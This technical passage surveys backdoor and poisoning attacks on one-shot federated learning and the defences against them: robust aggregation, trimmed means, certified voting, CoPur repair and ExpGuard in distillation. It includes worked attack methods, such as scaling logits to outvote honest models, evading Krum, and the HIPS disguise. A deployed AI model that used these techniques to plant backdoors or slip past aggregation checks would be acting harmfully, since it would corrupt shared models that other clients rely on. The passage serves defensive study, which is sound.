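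Having no later rounds helps simple attacks most, because the best attacks survive those rounds anyway. A one-shot attacker also doesn't need to make the backdoor durable. However, many one-shot servers train a new student model that inherits none of the clients' weights, so the backdoor has to pass through the predictions or the training data instead.

### What the attacker can no longer learn

Repeated rounds also let an attacker gather information. Liu, Hu and Shu (2022), in *Assisting Backdoor Federated Learning with Whole Population Knowledge Alignment*, designed an attack in which a malicious client uses the shared model to estimate the mix of classes across all clients, then adjusts its own data to match. This apparently helpful behaviour speeds up convergence, so honest updates are smaller when the client later plants its backdoor. A client that sees no shared model before its only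 upload cannot carry out this attack.

The optimised triggers in the table also depend on the shared model, because the attacker adjusts the pattern until that model associates it with the target class. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, such triggers worked up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. A one-shot attacker would have to optimise the trigger on its own model and hope that it also works on the other clients' models. FENS and OFedED weaken this protection because they send client models back to the clients.

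In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) study an attacker that knows the defence and sees every honest update before submitting its own in each round. One defence they attacked, Krum, keeps only the upload closest to its neighbours. The attacker searches between the average honest update and its ideal backdoored one for the most harmful point that Krum would still select. With one malicious client out of 20, the backdoor worked 97% of the time on CIFAR-10. A one-shot attacker that cannot see the other uploads would have to guess where that point lies.

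A one-shot attacker can usually count on taking part, because most one-shot methods collect a model from every client. In ordinary federated learning, a malicious client may wait many rounds to be selected.

### No history to compare

A server with many rounds can check whether a client behaves consistently. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that the server needs information from past rounds to defend against some attacks. In these attacks, malicious clients add the same small bias every round, hidden within the natural variation of honest updates. On some problems, any aggregation rule that ignores past rounds, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, leaves an error that more training cannot remove.

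Their remedy is to average each client's updates over time. Suppose honest updates vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker adds a constant push of 0.3. In one round, the random variation hides the push. Over 100 rounds, the random variation in a client's average falls to 0.1, so the push stands out at three standard deviations. A single upload prevents the server from averaging this way, but it also prevents the attacker from building up small pushes. The proof concerns attacks that damage training in general, and Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate problem.

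Defenders against backdoors may lose little by not having clients' earlier updates. FLDetector uses those updates to predict each client's next one and flags clients whose updates don't match the prediction. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, only 40% of the updates it flagged were malicious, and it caught only 20% of the malicious ones. A variant of Krum that compares updates within a single round did much better, with both figures between 82% and 85%. However, the researchers gave it the number of malicious clients in each round, which a real server would not have.

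### Honest clients that look like attackers

Comparing uploads within one round is hardest when clients hold different data. Karimireddy and colleagues showed the problem without an attacker, using handwritten digits in which half the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. The median and Krum kept choosing updates for the two most common classes, and the model never learned the other eight. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw a milder version in word prediction, where median-based aggregation lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% without any attack.

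One-shot learning probably makes it harder to tell a backdoored model from an honest but unusual one. In ordinary training, every client starts each round from the same shared model and trains briefly, so the server can measure how far each upload has moved and in which direction. One-shot clients often train to completion, so a clinic with an unusual mix of patients may upload a model that differs from the rest as much as a backdoored one does. Rejecting it could remove the only model that recognises a rare disease.

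### More time to inspect each model

The one-shot server does gain time to inspect each model. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 setup, ten clients upload in each round, so 300 rounds produce 3,000 models to check, and every check delays the next round. A one-shot server with 20 clients has 20 models to check and no next round to delay, so it can spend hours on each model, examining its weights and running it on any available inputs.

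Each malicious upload should also contain more evidence of the backdoor than it would in multi-round training. An attacker with many rounds can build a backdoor gradually, through updates that differ only slightly from honest ones. A lone attacker with one round has to put the whole backdoor into one model, though several attackers could still divide it among themselves.

Time alone is not enough for a defender to find the trigger. Amato and colleagues identify the lack of central or proxy data as a serious obstacle to checking one-shot models. The defence that Fenaux and colleagues recommend needs a small clean dataset, which in their main example is 2,000 images, or 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

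### The conflict with secure aggregation

Inspection also requires the server to see each client's model. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent this, because a model can reveal information about its training data. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number. One client adds it to its upload and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the total.

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the weights 5, 7 and 9. A and B agree on 40, A and C on 15, and B and C on 22. A uploads $5 + 40 + 15 = 60$, B uploads $7 - 40 + 22 = -11$, and C uploads $9 - 15 - 22 = -28$. The server adds these and gets 21, the correct total, but learns none of the three weights. It can compute an average model but cannot detect whether a client sent something strange or identify which one did.

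A server that sees only the sum of the clients' weights cannot ensemble their models or inspect them individually. An ensemble needs each model's prediction, which the server cannot recover from the sum. In the earlier example of two small networks that both compute an absolute value, the weights add up to zero and both functions are lost. DENSE also needs the separate models to train its generator and to read their batch-normalisation statistics. Without the separate models, the server would have to fall back on one-round averaging, which performs badly under label skew.

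Clients could instead upload predictions on a fixed set of public inputs, and secure aggregation could sum their logits. The server would get the plain ensemble average without seeing any model. But it could not examine, exclude or down-weight one client's predictions, and the approach does not suit methods that keep generating new inputs.

Fenaux and colleagues note that cryptographic proofs can still show that a hidden update is below a size limit without revealing the update. Such a limit stops the crudest form of model replacement, but their attacker got around it by scaling its update to the permitted maximum in each round. With one malicious client out of 20, the backdoor worked 90% of the time.

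### Two surveys, two kinds of security

Two 2025 surveys appear to disagree about whether a single round makes federated learning safer. Liu and colleagues write that it may provide stronger security when combined with existing privacy methods. Amato and colleagues write that one-shot learning makes the whole training pipeline hard to secure, especially against poisoned models.

The two claims are partly about different things. Liu and colleagues make theirs after describing three ways to protect clients' data: differential privacy, which adds noise to what clients share; secure multi-party computation, which lets parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs; and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. They are concerned with privacy, and fewer uploads give an observer less to study. Amato and colleagues' warning about poisoning is about integrity,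 meaning whether the final model does what it should. Both claims can be true, and neither survey tests them with a backdoor experiment.

The surveys agree that fewer exchanges reduce the risk of privacy leaks, but Amato and colleagues see a new difficulty because many privacy methods spread their protection over several rounds, while a one-shot system must add it all at once. They cite an experiment in which differential privacy reduced one-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12% to 18%.

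The choice of privacy method also affects how vulnerable a model is to backdoors. Differential privacy can weaken them because it limits the size of each client's update and adds noise. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this in ordinary federated learning with 1,000 clients per round. The attack still worked when 5% of clients were malicious, and settings strict enough to stop it greatly reduced the model's accuracy. Secure aggregation doesn't weaken backdoors, and it prevents the server from inspecting each client's model.

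## Combining client predictions: how backdoors get through and how robust rules limit them

When an input contains the trigger, the backdoored model's prediction conflicts with those of the honest models. The ensemble's answer then depends on how confident the honest models are and on how the server combines the predictions.

### One backdoored model among ten

Suppose ten clients upload models, and one model is backdoored to classify images carrying a trigger as "cat". On an image of a dog with the trigger, each of the nine honest models gives "dog" a logit 4 higher than "cat".

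If the server averages logits, the honest models' logits for "dog" exceed those for "cat" by a total of 36. The backdoored model outweighs them if its own logit for "cat" is more than 36 above its logit for "dog", which is always possible because logits have no upper limit. Ordinary training rarely produces such a gap, because a gap of 10 already gives one class a probability above 99.99%. But the attacker can multiply the weights and biases of the model's last layer by four, which turns a gap of 10 into 40. This scaling doesn't change which class the model ranks first on any input, but it gives the model more influence over clean images, including those it gets wrong. To avoid that, the attacker can train the model to produce the large gap only when the trigger is present.

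Averaging probabilities limits the damage, because one client can add at most 1 to the total for any class. Suppose an honest model that has learned about dogs gives "dog" 0.9 and "cat" 0.05. A model whose client had no pictures of dogs gives "dog" 0.1 and "cat" 0.3, and spreads the rest over other classes. The backdoored model gives "cat" 1. The totals depend on how many of the nine honest models recognise the dog:

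| Honest models that recognise the dog | Total for "dog" | Total for "cat", honest models only | Total for "cat", with the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.1 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 1.45 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.45 | 3.45 |

The attack fails by a wide margin when all nine honest models recognise the dog. It succeeds, by 3.2 to 2.5, when only two do. When only one does, the honest models already predict "cat" without the attack. In general, $m$ backdoored models succeed if the true class's total lead over the target class among the honest models is less than $m$. With the same nine honest models, three backdoored models would succeed even when four of the nine recognised the dog.

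A backdoor therefore works best on classes that few clients have trained on, and label skew creates many such classes. The attacker may also be able to reduce the honest models' lead by its choice of trigger. The multi-round attack in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) optimises the trigger pattern together with the malicious client's training. A pattern that also confuses honest models would give the backdoored model a smaller lead to overcome.

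### Learned weights and trained aggregators

Some servers learn how much weight to give each client's predictions. The effect of this weighting on backdoors has so far been inferred from the methods' design rather than measured.

Co-Boosting multiplies each client's logits by a learned weight. If all ten clients have a weight of 0.1, the backdoored model in the example needs a gap above 36. Doubling that model's weight lowers the threshold to 18. Halving it raises the threshold to 72, but the attacker keeps some influence unless the weight is zero.

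Dai and colleagues choose the weights that make the ensemble most accurate on synthetic images. A backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger, so these images give the server little reason to reduce its weight. A malicious client with plenty of good data could even receive a higher weight than most honest clients, though one with poor data would probably lose influence. A backdoored model's weight might also rise if the generator produced trigger-like images labelled with the target class, because the model would confidently predict that class.

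The small network that combines logits in FENS may learn to ignore a client's scores for classes the client has never seen, so an attacker would benefit from having good data on its target class. The network could also learn to rely on a high "cat" score only when other clients' scores partly agree. However, its training examples contain no triggers, so it is not trained to handle a model that suddenly contradicts all the others. Very large logits would also lie far outside the range it was trained on. The aggregator described by Allouah and colleagues sets negative signals to zero but places no upper limit on positive ones, so it can pass large logits on to the final scores.

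### Dropping the extreme predictions

A robust rule limits how far a few clients can move the result, whatever they send. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) analysed such rules for ensembles of separately trained models, including those in one-shot federated learning. In the paper's setting, clients keep their models and answer the server's queries with probability vectors.

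For each input $x$, up to $f$ of the $n$ clients may replace their answers with any probability vectors they like, where $f$ is less than half of $n$. The server doesn't know which clients are corrupted, and they may differ from one input to the next. If $\Gamma_f(x)$ is the set of all answers the server could then receive, a combining rule $\psi$ has the robust error

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z \in \Gamma_f(x)} \mathbf{1}\{\psi(z) \neq y\}\Big]$$

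An input counts as an error if any allowed corruption could make the rule choose a wrong class. Dhasade and colleagues show that the chance of such an error is at most the error rate of the best rule on uncorrupted answers plus the chance that some corruption could make the robust rule disagree with that best rule.

The main robust rule in the study is the trimmed mean. For each class, the server sorts the $n$ probabilities, discards the $f$ lowest and the $f$ highest, and averages the rest:

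$$\text{trimmed mean} = \frac{p_{(f+1)} + p_{(f+2)} + \cdots + p_{(n-f)}}{n-2f}$$

Here $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest probability. With 17 clients and $f = 4$, the server averages the middle nine values. The median uses only the middle value, or the average of the middle two if the number of clients is even.

Trimming works well when the honest models make similar predictions. Suppose the nine honest models in the earlier example all give "dog" 0.5 and "cat" 0.42. The backdoored model gives "cat" 1 and "dog" 0, so plain averaging picks "cat", with a total of 4.78 against 4.5 for "dog". Discarding the highest and lowest scores for each class removes both of the backdoored model's scores. The trimmed means are then 0.42 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", so "dog" wins. The same rule applied to logits would also discard the gap of 40.

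When only two of the nine honest clients recognise the dog, trimming removes the attacker's influence but still chooses the attacker's class, "cat". The server discards the attacker's extreme scores, but it also discards one of the two scores of 0.9 for "dog", which leaves trimmed means of 0.20 for "dog" and 0.27 for "cat". These means would be the same if the tenth client were honest but had never seen a dog. Plain averaging would get that attack-free case right, because the scores total 2.6 for "dog" and 2.5 for "cat". The median also chooses "cat" in both cases, with 0.1 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat".

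### How much agreement the guarantee needs

Robust averaging rules come with a guarantee that their result stays close to the average of the uncorrupted answers. Dhasade and colleagues point out that this doesn't protect the final decision, and they give a small counterexample with three clients and three classes. One version of it has the clients return

$$(1,\,0,\,0),\qquad (0,\,1,\,0),\qquad (0.5,\,0.47,\,0.03)$$

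The average is $(0.50, 0.49, 0.01)$, so the ensemble chooses the first class. A robust rule might return $(0.49, 0.50, 0.01)$. These vectors are only about 0.014 apart, but they give different classes. The original example uses a variable in place of 0.01, so the distance can be arbitrarily small.

A guarantee about the decision therefore also has to consider the margin, which is the difference between the two highest class averages. It also depends on how much the clients disagree. The paper measures disagreement by $\sigma_x$, the standard deviation of the clients' probabilities for whichever class they disagree on most. The trimmed mean is certain to choose the same class as the honest average if

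$$\text{margin} > 2\,(a+b)\,\sigma_x, \qquad a = \frac{\sqrt{6fn}}{n-2f}, \qquad b = \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}$$

In the proof, $a$ bounds the distance between the trimmed mean and the average of the clients that stayed honest, and $b$ bounds the distance between that average and the average all $n$ clients would have given without corruption. Any class score can therefore move by at most $a + b$. The sum is multiplied by two because the leading class's score can fall by that much while another's rises by the same amount. If $2(a + b)$ is less than the margin, the leading class stays ahead.

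With $n = 17$ and $f = 4$, $a$ is about 2.24 and $b$ is about 0.55, so the margin must be more than 5.6 times the disagreement $\sigma_x$. The margin must therefore exceed 0.28 when $\sigma_x$ is 0.05, and 0.56 when it is 0.1. A margin cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is useless once $\sigma_x$ reaches about 0.18. With one malicious client among the 17, the multiplier falls to about 1.8.

These conditions are hard to meet under label skew. Suppose 16 of the 17 clients would give the correct class 0.9, and the other, which has never seen the class, would give it 0.1. The standard deviation for that class is 0.19, so the required margin is 1.05, which is impossible. One such client is enough to lose the guarantee. However, the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the rule often works when they fail. In this example, the trimmed mean would still choose correctly if four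 clients turned malicious, since at least eight of the nine values it kept for the correct class would be 0.9.

Experiments by Dhasade and colleagues support the general pattern. When they varied the skew in their datasets, the trimmed mean made fewer errors as the ratio of margin to disagreement rose. Errors increased with the number of malicious clients, but less so when clients held similar data.

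### Training the aggregator on corrupted answers

The same study also tried a trained aggregator, based on an architecture called DeepSet. A small network $\rho$ turns each client's probability vector $z_i$ into a set of features. The server averages these features, and a second small network $\mu$ turns the average into class scores:

$$\phi(z_1,\dots,z_n) = \mu\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \rho(z_i)\right)$$

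An average doesn't depend on the order of the clients, so the aggregator treats them all alike. Unlike FENS's aggregator, it cannot learn that a particular client is reliable on birds, but it can learn to interpret patterns within a single client's prediction. Ignoring the order also makes training easier, because there are 2,380 ways to choose four malicious clients out of 17, compared with 57,120 if their order matters.

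Dhasade and colleagues made the aggregator robust through adversarial training, which here means training it on corrupted answers. For each labelled example, they picked up to $f$ clients at random, replaced their answers with random probability vectors, and adjusted those vectors in 50 small steps to increase the aggregator's loss as much as possible. With 17 clients, they repeated this for 300 random choices of malicious clients. They estimated the worst loss from the results, then updated the aggregator to reduce it. In use, the aggregator also takes a trimmed mean of the features instead of their average. They call the full method DeepSet-TM.

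Training the aggregator took about an hour and a half with adversarial training, compared with one to three minutes without it. Adversarial training also requires the server to hold labelled data, which many one-shot servers wouldn't have. The experiments set aside 10% of each training set for this.

They tested the rules on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 and on AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. In most tests, four of the 17 clients were malicious. The six attacks assumed different amounts of knowledge:

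- In logit flipping, each malicious client reverses the sign of its own prediction and scales it up.
- A second attack puts all the probability on the wrong class that the client itself considers most likely.
- A stronger version of it uses the wrong class that the whole ensemble considers most likely.
- The loss maximisation attack chooses the class the ensemble considers least likely.
- The class prior attack chooses the class that least resembles the ensemble's answer, according to a separate pretrained model.
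- The gradient attack adjusts the malicious answers step by step for each input, using full knowledge of the aggregator and the honest answers.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, where clients fine-tuned a large pretrained image model. "Worst attack" is the lowest accuracy under any of the six attacks.

| Rule | No attack, $\alpha = 0.3$ | Worst attack, $\alpha = 0.3$ | No attack, $\alpha = 0.8$ | Worst attack, $\alpha = 0.8$ |
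|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 77.9% | 25.8% | 81.4% | 48.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 74.0% | 32.5% | 80.1% | 54.1% |
| Median | 65.0% | 24.5% | 77.6% | 54.8% |
| DeepSet-TM | 77.7% | 38.6% | 80.8% | 57.0% |

Skew weakens robust rules such as the median. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the median lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 percentage points but raised accuracy under the worst attack by 6.4 points. At $\alpha = 0.3$, it lowered clean accuracy by 12.9 points and gave no protection. The trimmed mean did better because it keeps more of the clients' answers. DeepSet-TM lost almost no clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and was the most accurate under attack, though its accuracy at $\alpha = 0.3$ still fell by half.

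DeepSet-TM improved worst-case accuracy by 4.7 to 22.2 percentage points over the best simple rule at $\alpha = 0.5$. Most of this improvement comes from the gradient attack, which closely resembles the attack used to train the aggregator. Without it, the improvements in the published figures shrink to 2.1 points on CIFAR-10, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 3.4 on AG-News. The paper's own comparison of DeepSet-TM's components excludes this attack because including it would have favoured adversarial training.

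That comparison also suggests that training an aggregator only on clean answers can be risky. On CIFAR-100 at $\alpha = 0.3$, a DeepSet aggregator with neither defence fell to 30.8% under the worst of the other five attacks, while plain averaging fell only to 44.5%. The aggregator reached 55.0% with the trimmed mean alone, 54.1% with adversarial training alone, and 56.7% with both. On CIFAR-10, however, the undefended aggregator did slightly better than plain averaging, at 32.1% against 29.8%. FENS's aggregator has a different architecture, but it also learns from clean data.

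The median did better in earlier work. *FedRAD* (2021) used the median of client logits to train a shared model over many rounds, with label-skewed clients and attackers that had trained on wrong labels. One attacker made little difference to any method. With five, training on averaged logits became very noisy, while the median version remained among the best. With ten, some defences that compare the models' weights learned nothing, because the malicious models' weights looked much like the honest ones. These attackers make many mistakes, but unlike those in the later study, they don't choose the most damaging answer for each input, so the two results are compatible.

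### How a backdoor fits this model

A dormant backdoor is a special case of the corruption that Dhasade and colleagues allow. The malicious clients leave their answers uncorrupted until the trigger appears. Any guarantee that holds for every possible answer from $f$ clients therefore also holds against a dormant backdoor, provided that no more than $f$ clients are backdoored. The margin and the disagreement must meet the condition on the triggered input itself. Values measured on clean images would be misleading if the trigger also made honest models less certain.

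A backdoored model that the server already holds is also a weaker attack than those in the experiments. Its behaviour is fixed at upload, so the attacker cannot use the other clients' predictions or the correct label, or change strategy for each image. The attacker must also push every image towards the same class, whereas the strongest attacks in the study could choose whichever wrong class was easiest to reach.

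Even so, the experiments don't show how well these rules stop backdoors, because they use no triggers or fixed target class and report accuracy instead of attack success rate. An accuracy of 38.6% means that 61.4% of the answers were wrong, but these errors may be spread over many classes. A backdoor's success rate could therefore range from around 61%, if it exploited every error, to far less, if it rarely reached its target class. The attack that relies only on each malicious client's own prediction is probably the closest to a backdoor. On CIFAR-100 at $\alpha = 0.5$, it reduced the accuracy of plain averaging from 80.0% to 72.8%, while the gradient attack reduced it to 39.2%. A backdoor test would have to plant a trigger in some of the 17 models, choose a target class and measure how often the ensemble predicted that class.

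### Repairing the answers before combining them

A server can try to reconstruct what the malicious clients would have sent if they were honest, instead of discarding extreme values. *CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) develops this approach for systems in which each participant has a different part of the same example. In one of its tests, the participants are ten groups of sensors on a phone and a watch, and the task is to predict whether the user is sitting. Each participant sends a short vector of features, and the server joins these into one long vector $h$.

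Before any attack, the server trains an autoencoder on clean feature vectors, so that it learns which combinations are plausible. For example, a still accelerometer usually goes with an unchanging location. When a new vector arrives, the server looks for a plausible vector $l$ that differs from it in as few participants' contributions as possible. Minimising that number exactly is too hard computationally, so the method minimises a sum of distances:

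$$\min_{l} \sum_i \big\|[h-l]_i\big\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(E(l)) = l$$

Here $E$ and $D$ are the encoder and decoder, and $[h-l]_i$ is the change to participant $i$'s contribution. The constraint requires the autoencoder to reproduce $l$ exactly. The server then classifies the repaired vector.

Liu and colleagues proved that this method recovers the true features exactly if the autoencoder is accurate and the participants' information overlaps enough. The overlap is sufficient if, for any two plausible vectors, the honest participants' contributions differ more in total than the malicious participants' contributions do. Otherwise, the malicious participants could alter one plausible vector so that it is closer to another. If everyone sent identical features, the method could tolerate almost half of the participants being malicious. If only one participant could distinguish two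 situations, the server could not correct that participant's lies about them.

One experiment with CoPur comes closer to a backdoor than those on DeepSet-TM, because the attacker had a fixed target. On a dataset of captioned photographs divided among four participants, one malicious participant tried to make the server predict "grass". Accuracy fell to 4.5% without a defence and was 83.7% with CoPur. The attacker did not use a trigger but computed a separate attack for each photograph, using full knowledge of the server's model and the honest participants' features.

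CoPur also assumes that no one attacks the training process, whereas a malicious client in one-shot learning uploads a model that is already backdoored. This may matter less than it appears, because a backdoored model behaves normally on clean data, so the autoencoder could still learn what normal answers look like. Label skew could be a bigger obstacle, because when only two of ten clients recognise a dog, the other eight clients' answers contain little information for reconstructing those two.

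Dhasade and colleagues adapted CoPur to ensembles of client classifiers and found it fragile. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell almost to random guessing when they increased the strength of logit flipping from 1 to 16, or the number of malicious clients from one to four. They attributed this to its use of logits, whose size an attacker can increase without limit. CoPur was more robust on CIFAR-100 against the attack that uses the second most likely class. At $\alpha = 0.3$ with no attack, it was more accurate than DeepSet-TM on CIFAR-10 (70.7% vs. 66.2%) but less accurate on CIFAR-100 (73.9% vs. 77.7%).

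### Voting with a certificate

The simplest guarantee comes from counting votes. Each model votes for the class it considers most likely, so a client can change one vote at most, however large its logits are. Suppose class $y$ has $n_y$ votes and the runner-up $z$ has $n_z$. In the worst case, each malicious client takes one vote from $y$ and gives it to $z$, which reduces the lead by two. If $m$ clients are malicious, $y$ is certain to win as long as

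$$n_y - m > n_z + m, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m < \frac{n_y - n_z}{2}$$

If 13 clients vote "dog" and five vote "cat", three malicious clients could narrow the vote from 13–5 to 10–8 by switching from "dog" to "cat". Four could produce a tie at nine votes each.

The server can also apply the same calculation to votes that may already include malicious ones. If "dog" leads by 13 to 5 and at most three clients are malicious, "dog" would still have won had those clients been honest. The server can check this for every input without finding the trigger or the attacker.

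In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) turned this argument into a defence for multi-round federated learning. They divided the clients into separate groups, trained one shared model in each group and let the group models vote. Each client belonged to only one group, so $m$ malicious clients could corrupt at most $m$ votes. The server assigned groups by hashing each client's registered ID, which prevents clients from switching groups after registration. The researchers also proved that no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions about how the groups train their models.

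The researchers measured certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble provably classifies correctly despite $m$ malicious clients. On handwritten digits, with 1,000 clients (100 of them malicious) in 500 groups, certified accuracy was 81% when the clients had similar data and at most 74% when the data was label-skewed. A single model trained by federated averaging has a certified accuracy of zero with even one malicious client, because that client can change the averaged model arbitrarily.

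These certificates also apply to backdoors, because they hold whatever the malicious clients do. Cao and colleagues found similar certified accuracy on images with and without a trigger, which they attributed to small triggers rarely affecting clean models. In tests of an actual backdoor attack, voting was more useful when there were many attackers. With few or none, the attack success rate for a single shared model was generally no higher than the ensemble's.

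Dividing clients into more groups lets the vote tolerate more malicious clients, but each group then has less data, which makes the ensemble less accurate. The guarantee holds only up to a certain number of malicious clients, so an attacker who can register enough fake clients can exceed that limit. The guarantee also covers only the ensemble's votes, so if the server distils the ensemble into one model, the resulting model has no certificate.

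A second version of FLCert draws many overlapping groups of clients at random. In principle, it can certify against more malicious clients, but the server has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of groups. With 20 groups on CIFAR-10, the estimates were too uncertain to certify against even one malicious client.

Dhasade and colleagues reject FLCert for their setting because it requires control over training and because their malicious clients can change from one input to the next. The second objection doesn't apply to a one-shot server that holds a fixed set of uploaded models. Such a server can't run multi-round training within groups, but it can treat each upload as a group of one. FLCert's proof then applies, and a unanimous vote among 20 models would withstand at least nine malicious clients.

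Label skew makes this version much less useful. A vote contains no information about confidence, so a model that has never seen a dog counts as much as one that has. If two of ten honest models recognise the dog and the other eight lean towards "cat", then "cat" wins by 8 to 2. The server can certify that two malicious clients did not change this answer, but not that the answer is correct.

A one-shot server could reduce this problem by averaging probabilities within small groups of uploaded models and then letting the groups vote. FLCert's proof would still apply, because each client would affect only one vote. The scheme's accuracy is an open question. In the example, two groups of five with one dog expert each would both choose "dog", by 1.3 to 1.25. But with only two votes, a single malicious client could force a tie.

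## Distillation on shared data: poisoned answers and poisoned questions

Once a server has distilled its ensemble into a single student, it no longer needs the client models, but the student keeps what it learned from their predictions. If the distillation set is public or shared, an attacker can corrupt this training in two ways. A malicious client can give false predictions on genuine inputs, or someone can tamper with the inputs so that even honest models give the attacker's answer.

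A malicious client has more control over its predictions when it computes them itself. In federated distillation, clients usually keep their models and send only predictions, so a malicious client can look at each image and send any prediction it chooses. In most one-shot methods, clients upload their models and the server runs them, so the attacker has to build false predictions into the model's weights, possibly without knowing which images the server will use.

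It is hard to plant a backdoor with false answers alone. If none of the public photographs has a white square in the corner, no answer can directly teach the student how to respond to one. The attacker has to use something the photographs do contain, such as green cars. Suppose nine honest clients give "car" 0.9 for a green car and one malicious client gives "bird" 1. The average for "car" is still 0.81, so the student becomes slightly less sure about green cars but still calls them cars.

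### How much damage false predictions can do

Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, studied clients that send predictions instead of models. They ran their system, FedDistill, for ten rounds with 20 clients holding similar data. In each round, the clients started from the server's model, trained it on their own data and sent a probability vector for every image in an unlabelled public dataset. The server averaged these vectors and trained a new student model on them from scratch.

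In the main experiments, nine of the 20 clients are Byzantine. They see all the honest clients' predictions before sending their own, and they can coordinate. They try to reduce the student's accuracy, not to plant a backdoor.

If $\beta$ is the share of Byzantine clients, the student learns from

$$\bar y(x) = (1-\beta)\,\bar y_H(x) + \beta\,\bar y_B(x)$$

where $\bar y_H$ and $\bar y_B$ are the average predictions of the honest and Byzantine clients. Ideally, the student would copy $\bar y_H$ alone. For the usual distillation losses, the resulting error in the student's gradient has a fixed limit:

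$$\big\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\bar y_H) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(\bar y)\big\| \;\le\; C\beta\,\big\|\bar y_H - \bar y_B\big\| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,C\beta$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is the greatest possible distance between two probability vectors, such as $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The number $C$ depends on the student and the images but not on the attack. One Byzantine client out of 20 can therefore shift the gradient by at most about $0.07C$, and nine by at most $0.64C$. Model weights have no such limit, so one client can dictate the result of plain federated averaging.

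Roux and colleagues compared two crude attacks on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Federated averaging collapsed when 10% of clients sent random noise instead of weights, but FedDistill lost only a little accuracy when 45% of clients gave the same random label for each image.

This limit offers less protection against backdoors because it covers only the loss on the public images, and two students with similar losses there can still behave differently when a trigger appears. The limit also requires probability vectors, so a server that averages raw logits would first have to convert each client's logits to probabilities.

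Random labels are also a weak attack, probably because they give the student no consistent pattern to learn. Roux and colleagues therefore looked for the answer that would most increase the student's loss, and proved that it puts all the probability on the class the honest clients consider least likely. Dhasade and colleagues later used this loss maximisation attack against ensembles. Roux and colleagues also introduced the class prior attack, which picks the class least similar to the honest answer. This attack needs a pretrained model, which they acknowledge a real attacker might not have.

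When nine of 20 clients agree on a wrong class, that class gets the highest average probability unless the honest clients' average for the right class exceeds their average for the wrong one by more than 9/11, or about 0.82. The table gives the student's accuracy on CINIC-10 after ten rounds. When all clients were honest, it was 80.2%.

| Attack by nine of 20 clients | Plain average | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
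|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 76.9% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Loss maximisation | 54.6% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| Class prior | 45.9% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 79.2% |

### ExpGuard and its use of past rounds

The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to the clients' vectors. Cronus, an earlier defence, finds the direction in which the clients' predictions vary most and discards the 25% that stand out most along it, repeating this until half the predictions remain. Roux and colleagues ruled out trimmed means and class-by-class medians because the resulting probabilities may not sum to one, though a server could rescale them.

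The geometric median and Cronus both consider one image at a time, so a client can be slightly wrong on every image without standing out on any of them. ExpGuard, the defence Roux and colleagues designed, combines the evidence from the whole public dataset into an outlier score $\sigma_k$ for each client. The server then updates the client's weight $p_k$:

$$p_k \leftarrow p_k\, e^{-\sigma_k}$$

A client with a high score loses influence, and that reduction carries over into later rounds. The most successful version, shown in the table, calculates the score from each client's position along the direction that Cronus uses, but discards no clients.

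The attacks in the table are not disguised, so Roux and colleagues also designed a disguise called HIPS, short for "hiding in plain sight". It restricts malicious answers to mixtures of the honest clients' answers for the same image. The most damaging mixture is always an exact copy of one honest client's answer, so the attackers can try each of those answers and send the one that does the most damage.

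Under HIPS, ExpGuard's accuracy on CINIC-10 fell to 73.3% with loss maximisation and 72.9% with the class prior attack. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 66.8% without an attack to 49.3% and 46.4% respectively. Plain averaging was slightly more accurate than ExpGuard against disguised attacks, but much less accurate against undisguised ones. ExpGuard is therefore the safer choice when the server's operator doesn't know which kind to expect.

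HIPS would probably be less useful for planting a backdoor. If no honest client assigns "cat" a probability above 5% on an image, a malicious client using HIPS cannot either. Label skew would loosen this limit, because honest clients' answers would vary more.

Several parts of these defences can be used with a single upload. The geometric median and Cronus need only one set of predictions, and ExpGuard can calculate its outlier scores from the same set. These scores can use a lot of evidence, since the public dataset for CINIC-10 has 90,000 images. Calculating them took less than four seconds per round on each of the three public datasets that Roux and colleagues timed, the largest of which had a million images.

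A one-shot server cannot build up ExpGuard's weights over time. Suppose a malicious client's score exceeds an honest client's by 0.5 in every round. The malicious client still has 61% of the honest client's weight after one round, but less than 1% after ten.

The one-shot setting also limits the attackers. If everyone uploads at once, they cannot see the honest clients' predictions and must estimate them from their own models. Honest clients also never train on a poisoned student, whereas in FedDistill they do so from the second round onwards. FedDistill's server trains its final student from scratch, as in the one-shot setting, but the clients teaching that student have already learned from one another for several rounds.

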